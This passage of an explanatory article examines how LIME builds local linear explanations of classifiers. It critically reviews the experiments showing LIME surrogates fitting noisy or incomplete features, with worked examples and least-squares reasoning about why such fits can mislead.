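# When LIME fits a model's predictions using noisy or incomplete features

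## LIME, linear surrogates and interpretable features

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for models too complex to read directly, such as neural networks or forests of a thousand decision trees. LIME approximates the complex model near one chosen input with a weighted sum of a few features that a person can understand, and presents the weights as the explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists thirteen earlier variants and adds another.

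LIME's explanations are useful only if their weights reflect the model. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) gave a reason to doubt that they do in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, where they found that LIME could match a model's predictions almost perfectly using features that were close to pure noise. To interpret this result, we need to be precise about what LIME fits, and to what.

### Classifiers, boundaries and explanations after the fact

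A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class, such as spam or not spam, or one of ten digits. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and then pick the highest. With two classes, the choice changes where the probability crosses one half, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. A linear classifier on two numbers has a straight line for a boundary. A deep network's boundary can be too complicated to draw or describe, but a short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME therefore uses a linear model near one input, where it might do quite well even if it would describe the whole boundary badly.

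Explanations like LIME's are post-hoc. As Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) explain in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, they are generated after the model has been built, and the model does not use them to make its predictions, even when they are locally correct.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME needs two descriptions of the same instance. The context input c is what the complex model takes in, such as the pixels of an image or the lists of numbers that represent words in a text. The interpretable features x are the human-readable variables that LIME assigns weights to. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present. For images, they divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, and record whether each patch is present. The instance being explained has a one in every position.

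LIME then perturbs the input. It keeps a random selection of the ones, sets the rest to zero, and builds the matching input by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches. It repeats this N times (15,000 in the LIME paper's experiments on product reviews) and runs the complex model, f, on each altered copy. The output, usually the probability of the class in question, becomes the target for the fit. LIME uses nothing else from the model, so it works on any classifier, which is why its name includes "model-agnostic".

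Some copies resemble the original closely and others have lost most of their words. LIME therefore weights each copy by its closeness, using an exponential kernel:

π(xᵢ) = exp(−D(x, xᵢ)² / σ²)

Here xᵢ holds the interpretable features of copy i, D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight drops from 1 towards 0 as copies get further away. Ribeiro and colleagues measure D between the raw inputs. Al-Shedivat and colleagues restate the formula in the form above, with D between interpretable features. The copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood.

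On the neighbourhood LIME fits the surrogate, a simple model g whose only job is to imitate f:

g(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The number b is the intercept, the surrogate's output when every feature is zero, and wⱼ is the weight of feature j out of d. The original paper writes the sum without b; the restatement includes it. A weighted squared loss measures how badly g imitates f,

L(f, g, π) = Σᵢ π(xᵢ) · (f(cᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

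where cᵢ is the raw input that goes with xᵢ. The explanation is the g, among all linear models, that makes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) as small as possible. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite as soon as g has more than K non-zero weights, on the grounds that nobody can take in hundreds of them. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so they first pick K features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then set the weights of the chosen features by least squares. In most of their experiments K is 10. A person then reads off the result: a positive weight marks a feature that pushes the output towards the class, a negative weight one that pushes it away.

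Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, show that the kernel width σ can drastically change an explanation. They explained a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. The version of LIME for tables sets σ to 0.75, a choice they note is not explained. When they set it to 0.1, every weight in the explanation came out as zero. This is probably because a copy at distance 1 has a kernel weight of about 0.17 at σ = 0.75, but only exp(−100) at σ = 0.1. In practice, that leaves only the instance itself, and a single point is not enough to tell how the output changes with any feature.

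### An example by hand

Imagine a film review in which two words matter, "gripping" and "overlong", and a classifier that gives the review a probability of 0.58 of being positive. (The numbers are invented.) Let x₁ be 1 if "gripping" stays in and x₂ be 1 if "overlong" stays in. Take the number of deleted words as D², and choose σ² = 1/ln 2, a width of about 1.2, so that each deletion halves the weight. Two words allow four versions of the review, the original included:

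| Words kept | x₁ | x₂ | Model's output f | Weight π | Surrogate's output g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "gripping" only | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| "overlong" only | 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from the fit. With only two features there is no need for a penalty, so the task is to find the b, w₁ and w₂ that minimise

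(0.58 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5(0.84 − b − w₁)² + 0.5(0.34 − b − w₂)² + 0.25(0.42 − b)²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each unknown is zero, which gives three equations:

2.25b + 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1.275

1.5b + 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 1.00

1.5b + w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.75

Subtracting the last equation from the one above it gives w₁ − w₂ = 0.5. Substituting this into the other equations gives b = 0.50, w₁ = 0.30 and w₂ = −0.20. Near this review, then, "gripping" adds about 0.30 to the probability of a positive verdict and "overlong" subtracts about 0.20.

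The surrogate leaves out an interaction between the two words, though. In the model, "gripping" adds 0.24 when "overlong" is present (0.58 against 0.34) and 0.42 when it is absent (0.84 against 0.42). A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "gripping". Here it is 0.30, nearer to 0.24 because the copies that keep "overlong" are closer to the original and get more weight. The largest error, 0.08, is on the copy with both words removed, which has the smallest weight.

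### Features computed from the input

Deleting "gripping" changed the classifier's input text, which changed its output. The features in this example are derived, meaning that x comes from c and every change in x has a matching change in c. This is the usual case for LIME, and it is why a weight can describe an effect on the model.

How well LIME's linear surrogate describes a model depends on the interpretable features. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the choice of these features defines the question that the explanation answers. For text, the question is fairly clear, since many text classifiers accept a sentence with a word missing. An image classifier needs a full grid of pixels, so patches are usually painted over instead of removed, and the choice of colour affects the result. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that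 a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They hid every patch but one by filling each with its own average colour, as LIME does, and the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. Apparently the averaged patches kept enough edges and colour to influence the prediction, even though LIME treats them as absent. Using black, however, assumes that the network does not associate black areas with any particular class.

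Tabular data raises a different problem, because a numeric feature such as age has no natural "absent" state. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the public implementation of LIME divides continuous features into bins by default. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) specifies four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and an interpretable feature that equals 1 when a value falls in the same bin as the explained instance. Sokol and Flach show how this loses information. If the instance has the value 6.5 and its bin runs from 5 to 7, all values below 5 and all values of 7 or more become 0. A model might favour a class on one side of the bin and reject it on the other, but a surrogate built on this feature could not show the difference. Converting a 0 back into a row of data also requires a random draw, which makes the explanation less stable. *Explainability Fact Sheets*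 (2019) adds that because LIME bins the data before sampling, the samples resemble the whole dataset more than the surroundings of one instance. Only the kernel weights pull the fit back towards the instance.

Some model behaviour cannot be expressed with a given set of features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can express because the tone covers the whole picture. Sokol and Flach warn that even when the features are suitable, linear weights can mislead if the features depend on one another, as neighbouring words and adjacent patches generally do.

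### Features that stand beside the input

Al-Shedivat and colleagues use a broader setup, in which the interpretable features may be "arbitrary, non-derivative modalities of the data", meaning information from a separate source. One of their tasks is to classify clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context input is a set of satellite images, and the interpretable features are 65 variables from a survey of living standards, including the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick.

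Suppose a classifier takes only satellite images, and someone wants to explain its predictions using household survey answers. Changing the answer "brick walls" doesn't change the image, so the classifier returns the same probability. The survey answers are separate features, and perturbing them reveals nothing about the model. The loss function still requires pairs, each consisting of a set of features xᵢ and a corresponding input cᵢ. When the features are words, deleting a word from the text gives the new input, but no rule turns a changed survey answer into a new satellite image. The pairs have to come from elsewhere, for instance from other households, where both images and answers differ. Weights fitted to such pairs describe how survey answers vary with the model's output from place to place. This association can be worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the survey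 answers, since brick walls enter the classifier only as far as they are visible from above.

The difference is easy to miss because the formula is the same in both cases. One case can also become the other without any change to the dataset. This happens when random noise is added to derived features while the model still receives the clean image, because the noise doesn't correspond to anything in the model's input.

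### Fidelity, accuracy and what the model uses

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the complex model's outputs; *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it in much the same way. A common measure is R², the coefficient of determination, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute over the perturbed samples as

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − f̄)²

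where f̄ is the average of the model's outputs on those samples. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means that it does worse. For the film review the sum on top is 0.0100 and the sum underneath 0.1459, so R² is about 0.93. That is a close fit by most standards.

Neither this formula nor the loss uses the true labels. If the reviewer gave the film one star, the classifier's output of 0.58 wrongly labels the review positive, and so does the surrogate's 0.60, but the surrogate's fidelity does not change. A different measure, the explanation test error, is the share of test instances whose true label the surrogate gets wrong. This error will be low if the complex model is accurate and the surrogate is faithful. Because it depends on both, interpreting it as a measure of fidelity requires some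 knowledge of the model's accuracy.

A model's accuracy doesn't show which features it relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects.

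In that case the explanation was useful because the weights pointed to words that the classifier relied on. Whether they do so is a separate question from fidelity, and the original paper tested it directly. It trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting them to ten features for any one review so that the features in use were known. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence for LIME on word features, but the test used derived features, where deleting a word changes the model's input, and it needs models simple enough that the right answer is known in advance. It can't be repeated on the opaque networks that LIME is meant to explain, because the features they use aren't known.

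People often use fidelity to judge whether an explanation can be trusted. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos take high fidelity as a sign that the explanation describes the model's local behaviour reliably. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, similarly concludes from a high local R² that the coefficients represent the model well. A survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), counts inadequate features among the causes of low fidelity. But bad features do not always produce a poor fit, since the surrogates that Al-Shedivat and colleagues built on noise still matched the model closely.

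## The experiments with noisy and missing features

Al-Shedivat and colleagues asked, "Can we trust the explanations built on noisy or incomplete features?" They ran two experiments to answer this. In the first they added random noise to the interpretable features, and in the second they removed a random share of them. The work appeared as a preprint in May 2017, then as a short paper for a symposium at the NIPS 2017 conference, and, after several changes, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020.

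In each experiment, the researchers train a network on clean data, then add noise to the interpretable features X or remove some of them, leaving the context input C unchanged. LIME fits surrogates to the network using the altered features, and the researchers measure the explanation test error, which is the share of true labels that the surrogates get wrong. For comparison, they make the same changes to the features for their own model, the contextual explanation network (CEN). A CEN turns C into the weights of a linear model and predicts by applying that model to X.

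### Digits and film reviews

The first dataset, MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each image. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The second dataset consists of 50,000 IMDB film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They used 20,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

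Each dataset has a baseline, the complex model that LIME explains. For the digits it is a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides filters over an image to detect strokes and edges. For the reviews it is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of what came before. Both networks take only C as input, so changes to X don't affect their predictions, and each baseline is a flat dashed line in the plots.

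Each dataset has two kinds of interpretable features. For the digits, one kind is the image itself, shrunk to 20 × 20 grey pixels (400 numbers). The other is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), 729 numbers that record how strongly, and in which direction, the brightness changes in each small block of the image. For the reviews, one kind is a bag of words, which records the words in a review but not their order. The other comes from a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics (such as "script, acting, bad, plot"), and describes a review by how much of each topic it contains.

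Before the damage, these features differ a lot in how well a linear model can use them. Al-Shedivat and colleagues gave these test errors in the symposium paper:

| Interpretable features | One linear model for all the data | CEN | Baseline network, reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 8.00% | 0.76% | 0.75% |
| Digits, HOG | 2.98% | 0.73% | 0.75% |
| Reviews, bag of words | 13.3% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
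| Reviews, topics | 17.1% | 7.8% | 13.2% |

On the digits, a single linear model over the pixels makes more than ten times as many errors as the CNN. On the reviews, a linear model over the bag of words does just as well as the LSTM, but the LSTM was rather weak. In the same table, the best earlier LSTM of this kind has an error of 8.1%. This difference between the datasets affects how to interpret the results.

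The plots show LIME only with pixels and the bag of words, and the CEN with all four kinds of features. The results for LIME therefore cover only one set of features per dataset. Pixels are also an unusual choice for LIME, which normally works with patches of an image, whereas here each of the 400 features is the shade of grey of a single pixel.

### Adding noise

In the first experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues added Gaussian noise to X. Gaussian noise consists of random numbers from a bell curve, here one centred on zero, so the noise pushes a feature up as often as down. They set its strength through the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original feature values with the power of the noise. Engineers state this ratio in decibels (dB):

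SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

For features with an average of zero, power is the same thing as variance. Every step of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and the typical size of the noise goes with the square root of its power:

| SNR | Power of the signal relative to the noise | Typical size of the noise, relative to the feature's own spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10 times as much | 0.32 |
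| 0 dB | equal | 1 |
| −10 dB | a tenth | 3.2 |
| −20 dB | a hundredth | 10 |
| −30 dB | a thousandth | 32 |

The journal article's plots run from about −30 to 10 dB for the digits and from about −20 to 10 dB for the reviews. The features are slightly blurred at 10 dB, and very little of them remains at the lowest levels. At −30 dB, for example, a pixel with a true value of 1 might appear as −27 in one image and 40 in another, on a standardised scale where most values lie between −2 and 2.

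### Removing features

In the second experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues kept a random subset of the features and dropped the rest, varying the subset's size from 0 to 100%. The remaining features were clean. They explain in a footnote that the random choice is meant to resemble the subjectivity of a person who picks the features that seem meaningful.

That comparison is a bit loose. A person choosing words to explain film reviews would pick "awful" and "superb" long before "Tuesday", whereas a random draw gives all three the same chance. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing pixels at all. Still, random subsets test what happens when the explanation's vocabulary leaves out things the model might depend on, which happens in practice whenever someone has to settle for the variables available.

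### What happened to the errors

LIME's explanation test error stayed at the level of the baseline in both experiments. The CEN's error rose as the features got worse.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues give the error values only as plotted curves, so their written descriptions are the most exact account of the results. They write that LIME can "almost perfectly approximate the decision boundary of the baselines" at every noise level, and that it does so "essentially using pure noise". With missing features, LIME can again "perfectly fit" the original models. They report that the CEN loses performance in proportion to the number of features removed, and that it "fails to learn" under heavy noise.

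The plots support the word "perfectly" better for noisy pixels than for missing ones, because their error axes have different scales. The noise plot for the digits has a logarithmic axis, marked at 1, 4, 16 and 64%, so a surrogate with twice the CNN's error of 0.75% would be clearly distinguishable from it. The plot for missing pixels has a linear axis from 0 to 100%, where an error of 2% would look much the same as one of 0.75%. The overall result does not depend on such small differences, since blind guessing gets about 90% of the digits and 50% of the reviews wrong.

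A single linear model for the whole dataset gets 8% of the digits wrong even with clean pixels. LIME's surrogates are also linear, but with pixels that were mostly noise they did about as well as the CNN. This is because LIME fits new weights for every instance and takes its targets from the network, so the low error doesn't show that noisy pixels are good for recognising digits.

### From "the" boundary to "an arbitrary" one

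The conclusion became stronger over the years. In the symposium paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues wrote that explanations built on poor features "can overfit the decision boundary of a predictor" and are likely to mislead. Overfitting here means matching the predictor's outputs without finding a pattern that holds elsewhere. In a later revision of the preprint, they kept "the decision boundary" but replaced "very noisy features" with "essentially using pure noise" and added that the explanations are likely to be "meaningless". In the journal article, they wrote that such explanations "can overfit an arbitrary decision boundary".

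The first version describes what LIME did with two trained networks, while the last covers any classifier, which the experiments don't test. Both baselines had learned real patterns from real labels. Repeating the procedure with an untrained network, or one trained on shuffled labels, would test whether LIME matches an arbitrary boundary as easily. The journal article reports no such test. It uses the same two datasets and the same kinds of baseline, adds error bars to the plots, and mentions in a footnote that others found similar behaviour in 2019 when they deliberately manipulated explanations. The stronger claim may well be true, because if a fit does not depend on the features, there is no obvious reason why it should depend on the shape of the boundary.

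Al-Shedivat and colleagues also warn that a perfectly valid model might receive "absurd explanations", which would be unacceptable to someone who relies on them for a decision, but they show no example. The figures in the journal article display the weights that CENs gave to pixels, topics, survey answers and medical measurements, but no weights from LIME. Readers need LIME's weights to judge whether its explanations were absurd, because the explanation test error is not enough. A surrogate that absurdly gives large weights to random numbers could have the same error as one that gives every feature a weight of zero and gets its prediction from the intercept, which would correctly indicate that these features explain nothing.

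### Settings that nobody can look up

Readers can't tell which of these happened without knowing how Al-Shedivat and colleagues ran LIME. The symposium paper has an appendix titled "Details on Consistency of Explanations", but it contains only one sentence, which introduces a detailed description of the setup that does not follow. The main text refers readers to the preprint for details.

The appendix of the journal article is much longer. There Al-Shedivat and colleagues list the data splits, the optimiser and its learning rates, the number and size of the CNN's filters, and the penalties on the CEN's weights. On LIME they give only the general formula, in the background section. The formula includes an intercept, but they do not state whether the surrogates in the experiments had one. They also leave out

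- the number of neighbours for each surrogate, which matters because a linear model with more weights than neighbours can usually match every neighbour exactly, whatever the features are;
- the kernel width and the distance, which decide how many of those neighbours really count;
- any limit on the number of non-zero weights, such as the ten that Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used;
- the way of drawing neighbours, and whether each neighbour got fresh noise.

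LIME needs pairs of features and model outputs, but the published description does not specify how they were obtained. This is perhaps its most important omission. One way is to change the clean features, rebuild the image, query the network and then add the noise. Another is to use other images from the dataset with their noisy features. A third is to change x and leave c fixed, but then the network always returns the same output and a constant fits perfectly. The description is consistent with all three procedures, although they test different things.

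Al-Shedivat and colleagues report that LIME took 77 milliseconds per digit and 38 milliseconds per review. Based on the layer sizes in their appendix, the LSTM needs about 0.5 billion multiplications to read a 200-word review. With 15,000 altered copies, the number that Ribeiro and colleagues used for product reviews, LIME would need nearly 8 trillion multiplications, more than a single graphics card of the time could do in 38 milliseconds. So perhaps LIME used far fewer copies, or reused outputs that the network had already computed, or the reported time excludes the queries. The running times alone don't show which explanation is right. If LIME did use far fewer copies, the surrogate may have been fitted to fewer copies than it had weights.

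Even the number of weights is uncertain for the reviews. In the main text of the journal article, Al-Shedivat and colleagues limit the bag of words to the 2,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as "the", and use 200 topics. The appendix gives a limit of 5,000 words, and a table a few pages later lists 20,000 word features and 50 topics. Some of these numbers may belong to different experiments, but the discrepancy matters because a model with 20,000 weights is much easier to overfit than one with 2,000.

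The noise raises a similar but smaller question. Al-Shedivat and colleagues chose the variance "appropriately" for each ratio, but didn't explain whether they set it separately for each feature or used one value for all features. These options differ greatly for a bag of words. A rare word varies little from review to review, so noise with the same variance for every feature would obscure rare words at much lower levels than it would frequent words.

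Al-Shedivat published code for the project on GitHub as *Contextual Explanation Networks (CEN)* (alshedivat, 2020). The repository's front page gives no settings for LIME and describes the repository as under construction, with more details to come. It was last changed in March 2020, seven months before the journal published the article. No independent replication of the two experiments seems to have appeared, and anyone attempting one from the published text would have to guess most of the settings above.

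### Errors against the labels

Al-Shedivat and colleagues claim that LIME matched the networks, but they plot how often its surrogates got the true labels wrong. Two classifiers can have the same error rate and still disagree, because they may be wrong about different instances.

For the digits, this hardly matters. The CNN gets 75 of the 10,000 test images wrong. If a set of surrogates also gets 75 wrong, the two can disagree on at most 150 images, or 1.5%. Equal error rates are therefore almost as good as direct evidence that the surrogates and the CNN agree.

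The reviews leave far more room for disagreement. An error of 13.2% is 3,300 reviews out of 25,000, so surrogates with the same error could disagree with the LSTM on as many as 6,600, more than a quarter of the test set. This is a realistic concern because the linear model over the bag of words had an error of 13.3% without using the LSTM's outputs. Matching errors on clean word features would prove very little about LIME. Under heavy noise, however, the features hold almost no information about the label, and a surrogate could get the right answer only from the LSTM's output. So LIME must have followed the LSTM to a large extent there, though the error rate does not show how closely.

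The explanation test error also doesn't show that the surrogates approximate the network's decision boundary, because it checks each surrogate only at the instance it explains and compares only the top class. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.55, the surrogate passes. It also passes if it is right about this one review and wrong about every variation of it. A boundary is where the predictions change, so showing that a surrogate approximates it requires comparing the two models at other points nearby. Al-Shedivat and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their results show only that the surrogates always or almost always returned the network's class for the instances they were meant to explain.

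### Clean input for LIME, damaged features for the CEN

The two methods had different information, so the flat curve for LIME and the rising one for the CEN don't show which method is better. LIME queries a network that takes the clean image as input, and fits a surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate only has to reproduce the right class, or at least the class the network predicts, which is already in the data it is fitted to. The CEN also takes the clean image as input, but uses it only to choose weights. It must then apply those weights to the damaged features to make its prediction.

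The CEN's weights were also more constrained than LIME's. LIME solves for a new set of weights for each instance, while a CEN's weights must be a blend of a limited number of weight sets that all instances share. Al-Shedivat and colleagues list 64 such sets for the pixels and 32 for the bag of words. Fitting noise would therefore have been harder for the CEN even if both methods had been given the same targets.

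The CEN's errors did not have to rise, either. In the revised preprint, Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that a CEN can learn to ignore X when C already contains the information in X, which is the case for both digits and reviews. Such a CEN would keep a low error under any amount of noise. The errors did rise in the experiments, so these CENs relied on X at least in part.

None of this counts against the main finding about LIME, which does not depend on the CEN curves, but it does limit what the comparison can show. The CEN's error measures how well one type of network can predict labels from the damaged features, while LIME's error measures how well a surrogate can reproduce the predictions of a network that used clean features. An ordinary linear classifier, trained on the damaged features at each noise level, would have given a rough gauge of how much information about the label they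 still held. The published figures for such classifiers are for clean features only.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues could fairly answer that the difference is their point. The plots do support the claim that someone who uses a CEN with worthless features sees the accuracy fall and knows that something is wrong, while someone who uses LIME sees the same good numbers as before.

### The argument in premises

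The step from these curves to a conclusion about trust takes three premises.

1. LIME's fit survives damage to the interpretable features.
2. The damaged features carry little signal, either about the label or about the network's output.
3. A fit that survives such damage is no evidence about how the features bear on the prediction.

If all three hold, a close fit gives no reason to believe the weights, even when the features are clean, because the fit looks the same either way. Similarly, a thermometer that shows 37 degrees both under a patient's tongue and in a drawer gives no reason to think the patient's temperature is 37 degrees, though it may be.

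The experiments provide direct evidence only about the first premise. They support it well if "fit" means predicting the right class for the instance being explained, but much less well if it means agreeing with the network across a neighbourhood.

Both premises have to hold at the same point on the axis. At 10 dB the features are nearly intact, so a good fit there is unsurprising, and only the left-hand side of the plots supports the argument. At −30 dB the second premise is easy to accept for any single pixel, although 400 weak features together may hold more information than one does. The premise is less obvious for missing features, since the remaining pixels are clean and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. A person can usually recognise the digit from half of an image's pixels.

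The third premise is a logical claim that depends on the second. If the damaged features still carried a good deal of signal, a surrogate could still fit well by using them properly, and its fit would then be evidence. The third premise also doesn't settle whether the weights identify the right features in a given case, as they mostly did when Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models.

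## How a linear surrogate can match predictions without using its features

Al-Shedivat and colleagues say LIME overfit, but they don't show how its surrogates reached such low errors. A linear model can reproduce a prediction without informative features in several ways. Its intercept alone can equal the prediction. It can have enough weights to fit any set of numbers. Or LIME can fit a separate model to each instance, so no single rule has to hold across instances. Only having too many weights is overfitting in the usual sense of fitting the sample much better than new points from the same source.

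The calculations below are reconstructed from standard least-squares theory; Al-Shedivat and colleagues published nothing similar. They show what could have produced the flat curves, but the published settings are too sparse to establish the actual cause.

### The intercept

If a network gives the digit 7 a probability of about 0.9 on every altered copy of an image, a surrogate with an intercept of 0.9 and zero weights reproduces those predictions. The features could be pixels or random numbers, because the surrogate multiplies them all by zero.

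In the earlier film review example, a surrogate that can use neither word has to return a constant. The best constant is the weighted average of the model's outputs, 1.275 / 2.25, or about 0.57. The model gave the original review 0.58, so the constant is closer to the prediction than the surrogate that used both words, which returned 0.60. Over the whole neighbourhood, the two-word surrogate fits better, with an R² of 0.93 compared with about zero for the constant. The explanation test error measures only whether a surrogate predicts the same class as the model for the original review, and both surrogates do.

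A constant is one of the linear models that LIME can choose, so the best linear surrogate can't do worse than the best constant, whose mean squared error is the variance of the model's outputs. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives the same bound for the best local linear explanation, using the model's variance in the neighbourhood. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error of the best surrogate is at most 0.05, however bad the features are. In the extreme case of a neighbourhood with a single point, a perfect fit is trivial, as Li, Nagarajan and colleagues point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020).

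With ten digits, the intercept can match the network's prediction even more easily. LIME can fit one surrogate to the probability of each class, and with useless features each surrogate returns roughly the average probability of its class over the neighbourhood. Suppose the network classifies the original image as a 7 with certainty but recognises the 7 on only 60% of the altered copies. The surrogate for 7 then returns 0.6 and no other surrogate can return more than 0.4, so 7 still has the highest value.

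The constant would fit a fresh set of copies just as well, because it doesn't depend on chance patterns in the first set, so this isn't overfitting. The explanation is correct if the reader sees the intercept and the weights of zero. It becomes misleading when a display ranks the ten largest weights and leaves out the intercept, because the display will always have ten weights to rank, even if the largest is 0.001.

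### More weights than the sample can support

The next mechanism does involve the features, or at least their number. Take n neighbours with p features each, and let the features be pure noise, independent of the model's outputs. Subtract the average from the n outputs. The result is a list of n numbers that must add up to zero, so it can vary in n − 1 independent directions. The p features, with their averages also subtracted, cover p of those directions, and least squares reproduces whatever part of the outputs lies in them. Since the features have nothing to do with the outputs, the directions they cover are random, and on average they capture a share

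expected in-sample R² = p / (n − 1)

of the variation. The calculation doesn't ask where the outputs came from. They could be from a well-trained network, an untrained one, or a telephone directory. If this is how LIME fitted the noisy features, the claim in the journal article that it can fit an arbitrary decision boundary is right.

New points from the same neighbourhood reveal the problem. For Gaussian noise features and independently drawn outputs, the expected squared error on a new point gives a held-out R² of about

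1 − (1 + 1/n)(n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

as long as n is larger than p + 2. The digits have 400 pixel features:

| Neighbours n | Expected in-sample R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| 500 | 0.80 | −4.1 |
| 401 or fewer | 1 (exact fit) | below zero |

Suppose that the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1. An R² of −4.1 on new neighbours then corresponds to a typical error of 0.23, compared with 0.04 on the 500 neighbours used to fit the surrogate. Predicting the average every time would give an error of 0.10. The surrogate overfitted because it used the noise features to reduce its error on the sample, which made its predictions for new neighbours much worse.

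The result in the last row doesn't depend on averaging. A linear model with 400 weights and an intercept has 401 adjustable numbers, so it can fit 401 points exactly unless the features and intercept are linearly dependent, which practically never happens with continuous noise.

The uncertainty about the number of word features is serious for the film reviews. If LIME used 15,000 copies per review, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, 2,000 noise features would give an in-sample R² of 0.13, 5,000 would give 0.33, and 20,000 would give a perfect fit. All three feature counts appear in the journal article.

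### How kernel weights shrink the sample

LIME doesn't count all its neighbours equally. A common way to express what the kernel weights do to a sample is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ²

which equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single point has all the weight. As long as there are many more effective points than features, the expected weighted R² on noise is roughly p / n_eff, so a narrow kernel makes overfitting worse without changing the number of neighbours that anyone reports.

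The kernel width is therefore crucial, and with many features, narrowing it can sharply reduce the effective sample size. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give LIME's default width for tables as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which they consider too wide to be truly local. For 400 features, the default is σ = 15. If the features are independent, standardised noise and 5,000 neighbours are drawn, the effective sample size, excluding the instance itself, is about 4,800 at σ = 15, about 2,500 at σ = 7.5 and only about 220 at σ = 5. A surrogate with 400 weights that is safe at the default width can therefore overfit badly at σ = 5.

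Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME with LEMON, which also fits linear surrogates but samples differently. LIME draws points widely and then reduces the weight of the distant ones, so most of them contribute little. LEMON draws its points directly from the region where the kernel gives high weight. The researchers tested each surrogate on 50,000 newly generated points so that they would detect any overfitting. On a wine dataset with 13 features, with a neural network as the complex model and a kernel width of 0.1, LIME had a typical error of 0.064 and LEMON had 0.007. Across their datasets, models and widths, LEMON's error was 47% lower on average.

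A shortage of effective points would explain the result at narrow widths. It can't be the only cause, since LIME also did much worse at a width of 4 (0.811 against 0.339), where far more of its points are effective. At that width, LIME's samples probably don't reach far enough to cover the region the test points came from.

### What penalties and feature selection prevent

Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding λ(w₁² + … + w_p²) to the loss. It leaves the intercept alone. For 400 noise features and 500 equally weighted neighbours, a penalty of λ = 1, a common default in software, changes almost nothing: the in-sample R² stays at about 0.80 and the held-out R² improves only from −4.1 to about −3.6. A penalty of λ = 500 lowers the in-sample R² to about 0.47 and brings the held-out R² up to −0.15. (These figures come from a standard approximation for large random datasets.)

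The same ridge penalty λ can be weak or overwhelming, depending on the kernel width. The loss multiplies each squared error by its kernel weight π, so a narrow kernel shrinks the sum of the errors but not the penalty. Minimizing the loss then pushes all the feature weights close to zero, and a surrogate that would otherwise overfit returns little more than its intercept. This removes the false weights, but it doesn't make the features more informative, and the surrogate can still match the model's prediction at the instance as well as before.

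Limiting the number of features also helps, though less than it seems. With 500 neighbours, ten noise features chosen in advance would have an expected R² of 10/499, or 0.02. But LIME uses the outputs to choose its features. Out of 400 noise features, some will correlate with the outputs by chance, and the best ten together reach an R² of somewhat more than 0.1. On new points, their R² would be negative by about the same amount. So with a sample of this size, a limit of ten features prevents a near-perfect fit to noise, but LIME still returns ten features that look like an explanation.

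### A new surrogate for every instance

Al-Shedivat and colleagues computed the explanation test error over thousands of instances, and LIME fits a new surrogate to each one. The overall error can be misleading even if every fit is sound.

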